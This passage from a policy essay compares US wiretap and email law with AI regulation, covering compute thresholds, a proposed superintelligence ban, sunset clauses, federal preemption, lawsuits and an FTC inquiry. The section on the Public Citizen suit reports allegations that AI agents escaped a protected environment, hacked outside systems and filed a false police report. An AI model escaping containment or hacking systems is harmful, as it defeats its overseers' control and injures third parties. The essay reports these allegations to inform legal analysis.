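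The federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, uses a capability test instead. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could easily modify to reach human level also counts. These criteria don't depend on how a developer builds the system, so the proposal is far more technology-neutral than the state laws.

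### A model just below the line

Suppose that a Californian company trains a language model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

This is 90% of California's threshold, so the model is not a frontier model.

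The company then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards good answers. Suppose this takes another 0.8 × 10^25 operations and makes the model much better at programming. SB 53 counts a developer's later training toward the total, but the total is still only 9.8 × 10^25, so the company stays below the threshold if it stops there.

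The last improvement comes when people use the model. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 10^12 for this model. If the model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each and picks the best, each answer takes about 10^18 operations. When answers are easy to check, the results might rival those of a larger model that answers once. None of this computation counts as training, no matter how many answers the company sells.

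| Stage | Operations | Total that counts in California |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| 100 attempts at one problem | About 10^18 | 9.8 × 10^25 |

The same model's training compute would be almost ten times the European threshold. A model trained with one-tenth as much compute would fall just below that threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users.

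A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations for fairly ordinary products. Better training methods will also let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If those methods halved the computation needed every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. The threshold would then miss some models that needed special rules while covering others that no longer did.

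The threshold has the same weakness as the 180-day rule. In both cases legislators could not easily measure whether a message was abandoned or a model was dangerous, so they used a number whose meaning depended on what computers cost. The European drafters at least recognised the problem, and their Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to revise the figure.

### Other ways to decide which models count

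**Revenue or spending.** A law can apply to developers above a certain revenue or level of spending, whatever models they build. Revenue is easy to check, and companies with high revenue can afford to comply. If the law covered everything a large developer released, the company in the example could not avoid it by stopping at 9.8 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 does not go that far, because even a large developer is covered only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold.

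The objection to a revenue test is that it measures sales rather than danger. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no product could build a very capable model and still fall below $500 million in revenue. New York's legislature first tried to avoid this problem with a spending test. Its June 2025 bill covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, but the final version uses revenue. A spending test would have covered the laboratory, but it would also have exempted companies as training became cheaper.

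Capability tests directly address what legislators are worried about, and they would cover a model that gained its abilities from later training or from extra computation in use. But someone has to measure the capabilities, and the results can depend on what tools the testers give the model and how many attempts they allow. Developers also cannot test a model before it exists, so they might not know whether a training run was legal until the run had finished.

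The superintelligence bill would leave this uncertainty to the criminal courts. It would ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

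*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical commentary in Reason, argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. One trait the bill lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors' press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The sponsors could answer that they want to pause advanced AI development anyway, but Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. Because the listed traits are so broad, prosecutors, judges and the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to decide which systems could continue.

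The word "greatly" shows how hard that would be. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The original bill uses that term once and, as Reason points out, never defines it. The Justice Department got around the 1934 wiretap ban by supplying its own meaning for an undefined word, "divulge", and AI companies would have the same incentive to interpret undefined terms in their own favor.

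Legislators can set a numerical threshold and let an agency revise it as the technology develops. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's technology department can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Ohm's objection to delegation applies here. The FCC extended CALEA far beyond the problem that legislators discussed, and an AI agency could do the same with its law, or could raise its threshold because the industry lobbied for it. Companies that plan training runs months ahead would have to allow for rule changes. Still, Ohm's strongest reason for distrusting the executive was that it wrote the rules for its own surveillance. An agency that regulates private AI developers does not have that conflict of interest, except where the government wants to use their models.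 The European arrangement also limits the damage from a badly chosen threshold, since the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. This flexibility gives developers near the threshold less certainty.

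## When to legislate: timing in wiretap law and in AI law

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, regulators can change a technology fairly easily, but they know too little about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and the public depends on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

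Congress has faced both sides of this dilemma. In 1986 it could regulate email almost as it chose, because few government agencies were reading any, but it had to guess how people would use it. In 1954 members knew a good deal about telephone tapping but could not pass a bill, because the Justice Department relied on the practice and would not accept a warrant requirement.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse once they found a mistake, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. Crootof and Ard add that someone has to push for the correction. Under a permissive approach, where legislators leave a technology alone until it does harm, the people it harms have to organise and lobby for a rule. Under a precautionary approach, that burden falls on the people who profit from the technology. Small, rich and well-organised groups are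 better at getting mistakes corrected, so mistakes that hurt them tend not to last long. The CLOUD Act fits this pattern. Congress took less than two years to reverse a ruling that had hurt both the Justice Department and the large email companies, but it has left the 180-day rule, which hurts millions of scattered email users, in place for forty years.

### How long the rules took

The table below shows how long users of four technologies waited for a workable rule. A technology counts as in common use once about a third of American households had it or, for mobile phones, about a third of Americans. A workable rule is one that protected users, gave police a lawful way to get evidence, and held up reasonably well in practice.

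| Technology | Common use | First federal statute | Workable rule | Wait after common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | About 1920 | 1934, 14 years after common use | 1968 | 48 years |
| Email | About 1999 | 1986, 13 years before | 2010, from a court | 11 years |
| Cordless calls | About 1990 | 1986, 4 years before | 1994 | 4 years |
| Mobile-phone location | About 2000 | 1994, 6 years before | 2018, from a court | 18 years |

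According to census figures, 35% of households had telephones in 1920. For email, the table uses home internet access, which passed one-third between 1997 and 2000, although many people had email at work earlier. The mobile-phone date comes from the industry's subscriber counts. The cordless date is the roughest, because it is the midpoint between the dates of the two statutes on cordless phones.

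The 1934 ban counts as the telephone's first statute because the wartime ban of 1918 lasted only nine months. For location data, the first statute dates from 1994, when Congress set the standard that investigators later used to get Timothy Carpenter's records. Treating the 2018 *Carpenter* ruling as the workable rule is generous, since it covered only records spanning a week or more. Brookings reports that lower courts then disagreed about whether police needed a warrant for several other ways of collecting location data.

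Other definitions would change these results considerably. If common use means half instead of a third, the telephone reached it in 1946, when half of American households had one. That was twelve years after the 1934 ban, and the telephone's wait for a workable rule falls from 48 years to 22. The waits for email and location fall only slightly, to about 9 and 15 years. If only statutes count as workable rules, email and location still do not have one. With both changes, telephone callers had the shortest wait, at 22 years, compared with 25 years so far for email users and about 23 for mobile-phone users.

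Under any of these choices, passing a statute early did not guarantee a short wait. Congress set rules for email, cordless calls and phone location before any of them was in common use. Cordless users waited the least because Congress deleted the mistaken provision eight years later.

### A late statute and an early one

The Wiretap Act of 1968 came late and was mostly good, while ECPA, passed in 1986, came early and aged badly in several places. But a closer look at what went wrong in each case doesn't support the conclusion that Congress should wait.

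The drafters of the Wiretap Act benefited from the delay. They could draw on *Berger*'s list of defects in New York's law, New York's thirty years of experience with court orders, and the Justice Department's evasions of the 1934 ban. But the 1934 ban also came late. Congress passed it 58 years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, without any recorded discussion of wiretapping, and the ban failed. The delay was useful in 1968 because judges, senators and a former prosecutor had spent part of it finding out what the police were doing.

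The delay was also harmful. If Samuel Dash's estimate was even roughly right, the New York police alone ran thousands of illegal taps a year in the 1950s. The delay didn't help Congress with the next technology either. Companies were already sending computer data over telephone lines in 1968, and the new statute's ban on "aural acquisition" did not protect that data.

ECPA's early date explains only some of its faults. The 180-day rule and the unclear definition of "electronic storage" probably came from guessing how email would develop. But the missing suppression rule came from a bargain with the Justice Department. Congress based the weak standard for pen registers on what the department was already doing, and it left out location records even though its own advisers had warned about them. If Congress had waited until 1996, it would have known about web mail, but it would still have had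 to bargain with the department, which by then would have had more email searches to defend.

Congress did more damage by failing to revise the law later than by passing it early. The 180-day rule did little harm for its first ten years, because most people downloaded their mail. If Congress had repealed it when web mail arrived, hardly anyone would remember it. Brookings counts reform bills in every Congress for the past fifteen years, but none has fixed the rule. The *Warshak* ruling limited the harm after 2010, but by then web mail was fourteen years old.

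The long delay for the telephone was also largely a failure to revise an existing law. Of the 48 years in the table, 34 came after Congress had passed a statute. By 1940, members of Congress could see that the Justice Department had found a way around the ban, and the House held hearings on the problem in 1953.

### What made Congress act

Congress has rarely changed wiretap law just because the law was out of date. A reorganisation of the regulators produced the 1934 ban, probably by accident. Congress passed the 1968 law after two Supreme Court rulings had taken away methods that police used and riots had made crime a leading political issue. The Church Committee then exposed decades of spying on Americans, and the scandal led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. A 1972 ruling that the government needed a warrant for domestic security wiretaps had already weakened the old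 system.

In 1986 Congress acted on an industry's request, supported by expert advice. The FBI asked for the 1994 law on network design, terrorist attacks prompted the changes of 2001, and the government's loss in a court case led to the CLOUD Act in 2018.

Expert advice alone did not produce a law in any of these cases. The 1985 study by Congress's technology advisers covered both email and cellular location. Email companies campaigned for a statute because they wanted customers to trust their product, and they got one within a year. Cellular companies had no similar reason to campaign over location records, and Congress did not act on that part of the study. Scandal did not always lead to legislation either, since neither Dash's book in 1959 nor the Senate hearings of 1965 produced a law.

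Court rulings have most reliably prompted Congress to act when they took away something investigators needed. *Warshak* required a warrant, which investigators could usually get, and Congress has not responded to it.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it, which forces a vote even if no court ruling or scandal does. Neither the Wiretap Act nor ECPA had a sunset clause for its main rules, but two later surveillance laws did.

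In the Patriot Act of October 2001, Congress set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005. One was the change that let police get stored voicemail with an ordinary warrant. The wider definition of a pen register, which Ohm criticises, was not among them. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent, including the voicemail rule. It kept renewing the other two, on roving taps and business records, without major changes until 2015.

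In 2015 the deadline did help produce a reform. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had revealed in 2013 that the agency was using the business-records provision to collect most Americans' telephone records. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the provision did not allow this. The provision was due to expire on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection and extended the provision to 2019. After one more short extension, it lapsed in March 2020, and Congress has not restored it.

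The other example is section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the results for a particular American's name. Reformers want the FBI to get a warrant before it runs such a search.

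| Date | What Congress did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Renewed section 702 for five years | Nothing |
| January 2018 | Renewed it for six years | Required a court order for a narrow class of FBI searches |
| December 2023 | Extended it for four months | Nothing |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | Tightened the FBI's search rules, but made more kinds of company help with surveillance |
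| April 2026 | Extended it twice, first to 30 April and then to 12 June | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Let it expire | |

The warrant requirement came closest to passing in April 2024, when the House split 212 to 212 and the amendment failed.

By 2026 routine renewal was no longer possible. The House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal President Trump had demanded, so Congress passed a stopgap, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public (2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill made modest reforms. It increased the criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to write a justification for searches about Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day Congress instead passed a six-week extension, which the House approved by 261 votes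 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies. Democrats had opposed any extension since the announcement, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. The privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) argues instead that Republican leaders caused the impasse by refusing to allow votes on meaningful reforms. Both explanations could be true, since reformers had held up renewal for weeks before Trump announced his choice.

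The expiry had little immediate effect on surveillance because the court that supervises the programme had already approved it for another year, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The more important deadline may be January, when a new Congress arrives and Democrats take control of both chambers. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew section 702 before then. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to achieving them. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Members would then find it hard to vote against section 702 without also voting against the military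 budget.

Expiry dates have therefore led to routine extensions most of the time and to substantial reform once, in 2015, after a leak and a court ruling had already discredited the programme. But they have given reformers an advantage that supporters of the Email Privacy Act never had. Opponents of that bill lost nothing by letting it die in a Senate committee, whereas opponents of reforming section 702 will lose the programme if no new law passes.

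An expiry date puts pressure on whoever needs the law. It works well for a surveillance power, because the agencies have to ask legislators to renew it. If ECPA's ban on disclosing email had carried an expiry date, the pressure would have been on email users, and the Justice Department could have demanded concessions in return for each renewal. Legislators who want to use an expiry date to force reform should therefore attach it to the part of the law that the better-organised side wants to keep.

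### When the AI laws take effect

The main AI statutes in force or about to take effect rely on reviews rather than expiry dates:

| Law | When its duties start | Review |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027, and every year after that |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A new state office will report annually |
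| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with independent audits from 2028 | The audits examine companies' compliance, not whether the statute still works |
| European Union's AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | The European Commission must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and the whole Act by August 2029 |

A review does not force legislators to act on its findings. In 1968 Congress set up a commission to study the Wiretap Act. The commission reported in 1976, but Congress did not update the Act for new technology until 1986. California's review at least happens every year and covers the definitions most likely to go out of date. New York and Illinois start a year after California did, so their legislators will have some evidence from California before they decide whether to amend their own laws.

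The European Union has had more trouble with its timetable. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. CALEA, the 1994 law on wiretap-ready networks, had the same problem. Congress gave telephone companies until October 1998 to comply, and the Federal Communications Commission extended the deadline to June 2000 because equipment that met the standard was not yet available.

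Such a delay lets legislators settle the principle early and the details later, a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma. It also gives companies more time to lobby against the rules before they have protected anyone.

### Overriding the states

American states have legislated on AI much faster than Congress. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, counted about 100 AI measures in 38 states in 2025. Since then, much of the federal debate has been about whether to stop such state measures.

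Supporters of a pause on state AI laws say that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. S&P Global (2025) lists Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce among them, and quotes an industry group's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. The group represents technology companies that would benefit, so the estimate deserves caution. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause from a budget bill. That December, supporters tried to add one to the defence bill. The House majority leader said that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

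The 2026 proposals combined an override of state laws with federal rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), read the draft as possibly overriding all three.

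Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to drop the override. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft turned the existing floor for state legislation into a ceiling.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It would create a post in the Commerce Department to receive reports of serious incidents and require outside audits of the largest developers. The sponsors narrowed the override after seven weeks of comments, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, ARI, still objected,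 and its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the remaining override and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

In the Senate, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on their own bill with the majority leader, John Thune. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws. By late September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

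The history of wiretap law shows the risk of overriding state rules without replacing them. For eleven years after *Benanti* (1957), New York had a procedure for authorizing police wiretaps, but federal law treated those wiretaps as crimes because Congress had provided no lawful procedure of its own. Pausing state AI laws without enacting federal rules would create a similar gap. The Great American AI Act would have avoided that gap because it included federal duties for the largest developers.

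The Wiretap Act follows a different model, in which Congress set a national minimum in 1968 and let states require more. That is why California can require everyone's consent to a recording. States also acted when Congress did not. In 2015, three years before *Carpenter*, California required its own police to get a warrant for email and phone-location data. Businesses can fairly answer that California's consent law also produced thousands of lawsuits over ordinary websites. That is an argument for one national rule, though the lawsuits arose both because the statute was outdated and because California could set its own rule.

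The three-year limit in the June draft was a good use of a sunset clause. Unless Congress renewed the override in 2029, the states would have regained their powers. AI companies want the override more than anyone else does, so they would have had to return to Congress and defend it.

### Acting now or waiting

The best evidence for acting now comes from 1985. So few federal agencies were reading email that a bill restricting the practice threatened almost nobody's work, and it passed within a year. In 1954, by contrast, the Justice Department was already wiretapping and wanted to protect the practice. The chance to legislate before there is strong opposition has partly gone for AI, because the companies are already large and organised enough to campaign for an override.

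Congress may also write a worse law if it waits for a disaster. The FRONTIER Act's supporters say Congress "needs to act before the next major incident". In wiretap law, Congress refused the wider pen register definition several times, then adopted it just six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

Those who want to wait can point to the Wiretap Act, which was better than the 1934 ban because its drafters knew how the ban had failed. They can add that a weak early statute may be worse than none. The investigators in *Warshak* could use emails they had read without a warrant only because they had relied in good faith on ECPA. Similarly, the weak standard for pen registers became the starting point for internet data in 2001.

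But waiting helps only if someone uses the time to collect evidence. Congress learned little about police wiretapping between 1934 and the 1950s because the people who knew most about it had reasons to keep quiet. Similarly, AI companies know more about their models than any legislator does, but the state laws require the largest companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. So a legislator who thinks it is too early to decide what AI companies may build still has a good reason to want reporting rules now.

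A federal override could end the collection of this evidence or, if it included equally strong reporting duties, extend it nationwide. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the present Congress ends. If Congress passes an override before then, legislators will have seen one year of results from California and none from the other two states.

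## Where the comparison between wiretapping and AI breaks down

Most of the history of wiretap law concerns a government practice that the Constitution limits. AI is mainly a commercial product, and no constitutional rule limits how private companies develop it. AI also differs from wiretapping in the harm it might do and in how fast it changes. Each difference weakens some lessons from wiretap law more than others.

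### No *Katz* for AI companies

After *Berger* and *Katz*, police needed a sound legal procedure before they could use eavesdropping evidence in court, so they had good reason to accept a strict statute. No judge can put AI companies in the same position, because a company cannot violate the Fourth Amendment by training a dangerous model. The Constitution may even help the companies, since they can argue that a law forcing them to publish information violates their freedom of speech.

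Wiretap law has always covered private people as well as the government. The 1934 ban applied to every "person", the Wiretap Act makes private tapping a crime, and the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is the basis of most of the current suits over AI notetakers and voice agents. The Constitution didn't require legislators to pass these rules. In 1986 Congress also protected stored email because the industry wanted a law, even though the Constitution might not have covered it.

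The lessons about drafting apply fairly well to AI, because a legal definition can go out of date whether the law binds the police or a company, but the lesson that court rulings push legislators to act applies poorly.

The basic design of wiretap statutes is also hard to copy for AI. Hosein and Palow write in *Modern Safeguards for Modern Surveillance* that countries around the world ban interception in general, make exceptions for government agencies, and then regulate those agencies. This ban does the public little harm because few people have a good reason to listen to their neighbours' calls, whereas a general ban on developing AI would take away products that people want. California, New York and Illinois instead let companies develop frontier models and require them to report on the dangers.

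### The Public Citizen suit

Without a constitutional rule, people who want judges to restrain AI companies have to rely on older statutes. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. They are asking for an order barring further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices.

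Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident from July. The plaintiffs allege that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform. They say OpenAI did not discover this until days later. They also list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

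The plaintiffs then quote the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs say Anthropic also wrote in a securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

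- using AI for recursive self-improvement
- building AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- putting advanced systems into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting systems into use that hack other people's computers
- putting systems into use that could break free of the companies that made them

A judge is best equipped to deal with the hacking claim, because hacking is already a crime and the break-ins have already happened. But computer-crime laws generally punish people who act knowingly, and the plaintiffs stress that the agents acted without human control. The more independently an agent acted, the harder it is to prove that the company meant to break in.

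Unlike wiretapping, developing superintelligence is not a crime, though Sanders and Casar have proposed making it one. Plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that it is unfair or a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the public's health or comfort. Judges can stop a nuisance before it does harm, but in this case the judge would have to weigh a disputed chance of catastrophe against the benefits of better models, with no guidance from the legislature.

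The plaintiffs may not get that far, because private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. If they win, the order will bind only the five companies they sued.

State governments have brought similar suits. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida filed it, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. If the motion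 contributed to that decision, Florida got part of what it wanted without a ruling. But OpenAI chose the terms of the pause, much as Google chose when to stop answering geofence warrants.

Another group of plaintiffs wants the opposite. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit in which AI users in Florida and California allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google broke antitrust law by publicly agreeing to slow down. Both groups could win, because companies that obey a court order are not making an agreement with their competitors. But neither judge is responsible for deciding how fast AI should develop.

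### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also using a power Congress gave it in 1938 to act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". That wording covers AI companies without amendment. In autumn 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers.

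On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an anonymous source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

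The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what they did, as judges already do. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge let part of a suit over usage limits on Anthropic's paid plans continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading". The FTC could treat a false promise about safety the same way. Its deception rule is less useful against a danger that a company has openly described. Consumer protection law is also poorly suited to victims that never bought the product, such as a university library.

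*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. Secrecy was a problem for wiretap legislators too. Samuel Dash had to rely on anonymous wiretappers in the 1950s, and in 2013 Hosein and Palow wrote that Congress still lacked adequate information about phone-location tracking because of poor reporting. Unlike Dash, the FTC can compel companies to answer, so it may find out what happened in the security incidents even if it never brings a case. But it normally keeps such material confidential while it investigates, and legislators may have to wait for a lawsuit or settlement to learn much from it.

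FBI officials knew which telephones they were tapping and chose not to tell Congress, but an AI company may not know what its own agents have done, as OpenAI apparently did not for several days in July. A law that requires companies to report incidents will miss the ones they fail to notice, unless it also requires them to monitor their systems.

AI executives have also been far more open about the dangers of their work than J. Edgar Hoover was about his. The nonprofits are now quoting the executives' statements against them. If those quotations help win cases, company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less.

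### Harm that no court can undo

If someone illegally records Anna's call to Ben, she can sue for damages and ask a judge to keep the recording out of a trial. Nobody can make the listener forget what she said, but the harm is limited, and Congress can learn from her case and improve the law. Congress took eight years to correct its mistake over cordless calls, and the harm in the meantime was some overheard conversations. If a mistake in an AI law let someone use a model to start an epidemic, an amendment eight years later would do little for the victims.

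The most serious weakness in the comparison is that people may not be able to live with a mistake in an AI rule until legislators fix it. Much of the advice that the wiretap record supports is to pass a rule, watch how it works and revise it, which assumes that they can.

The difference is smaller for the AI harms that have already happened. The break-ins in the nonprofits' complaint resemble ordinary computer crime, which courts can investigate and whose victims they can compensate afterwards. Wiretap harms were also not always private or easy to repair. When the FBI tapped journalists and Martin Luther King Jr., it also threatened people's freedom to oppose the government, and no payment to the victims could fully make up for that.

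Wiretap law also tries to prevent harm in advance, by requiring police to get a judge's permission before they start listening. Florida's request for outside oversight of new models follows the same logic. But a judge reviewing a wiretap application uses a familiar standard, probable cause, to assess evidence about a particular crime. Someone reviewing an AI model would have to predict what it might do, with no settled standard for how much risk is acceptable. Approval can also become routine, as it did for wiretaps. The rules for new medicines, which require makers to prove a drug is safe before selling it, may be a better guide to this part of AI law.

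### Models that last for months

The police could tap a telephone wire in 1955 in much the same way as in 1895, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. If a company does so every six months and a lawsuit over one of its models takes seven years, as *Chatrie* did, the company will have replaced its leading model fourteen times by the final ruling.

Such a ruling could still be useful if it set a principle that applied to later models, but the judges would have spent years establishing how a discontinued product worked. Lawsuits like Florida's can move faster, because a judge may order a temporary halt before trial.

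Legislators can avoid much of this problem by regulating what companies do instead of describing their models in the law. For example, a duty to report break-ins by AI agents could last as well as ECPA's ban on interception has, while a compute threshold is likely to need revising much sooner.

### Britain as a check

The American record consists of a handful of statutes, and they are not independent of each other. The Wiretap Act was meant to correct the ban of 1934, and ECPA amended the Wiretap Act. Some of the apparent patterns could easily be accidents of American politics. Britain offers a partial check because it had the same technology but a different constitution.

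British police had occasionally tapped telephones since the telephone arrived, with help from the Post Office, which ran the network. From 1937 government policy, though not the law, required a minister to sign a warrant for each tap. In 1978 James Malone, an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned from details in a detective's notebook that the police had listened to one of his calls. He was never convicted, and he sued the police.

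In *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights recounts what followed. Sir Robert Megarry, the English judge who heard the suit, ruled against Malone in 1979. His reasoning was close to Taft's in *Olmstead*. The Post Office had made the recording on its own premises, so nobody had trespassed, and English law had no general right of privacy. He concluded that tapping could "lawfully be done simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". But he also wrote that the subject "cries out for legislation".

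The government considered his advice and rejected it. In April 1980 the home secretary told Parliament that interception worked only in secret, and that a statute would let courts inquire into it. In 1981 the government defeated an attempt to write its own warrant rules into law. It also declined to follow a royal commission's recommendation for a statute.

Malone took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a treaty that Britain had signed. In August 1984 the judges unanimously held that Britain had violated his right to respect for his private life and correspondence, because its law did not make reasonably clear when officials could tap a telephone. They also held that this right covered records of dialled numbers, which the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to protect in *Smith*. Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act the next year.

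| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A court allows police tapping and leaves reform to the legislature | 1928 | 1979 |
| A court rules that the government's eavesdropping violated people's rights | 1967 | 1984 |
| The legislature passes a full statute | 1968 | 1985 |
| Who approves a police tap under the statute | A judge | A government minister |

Hansard (1984), the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that the government promised a bill on 19 March 1984, more than four months before the judgment. It did so after the House of Lords, the upper chamber, passed an amendment on interception against the government's wishes, as speakers recalled in Hansard (1985). The dates of the judgment and the statute are therefore slightly misleading, although they fit the American pattern of a ruling followed by a statute.

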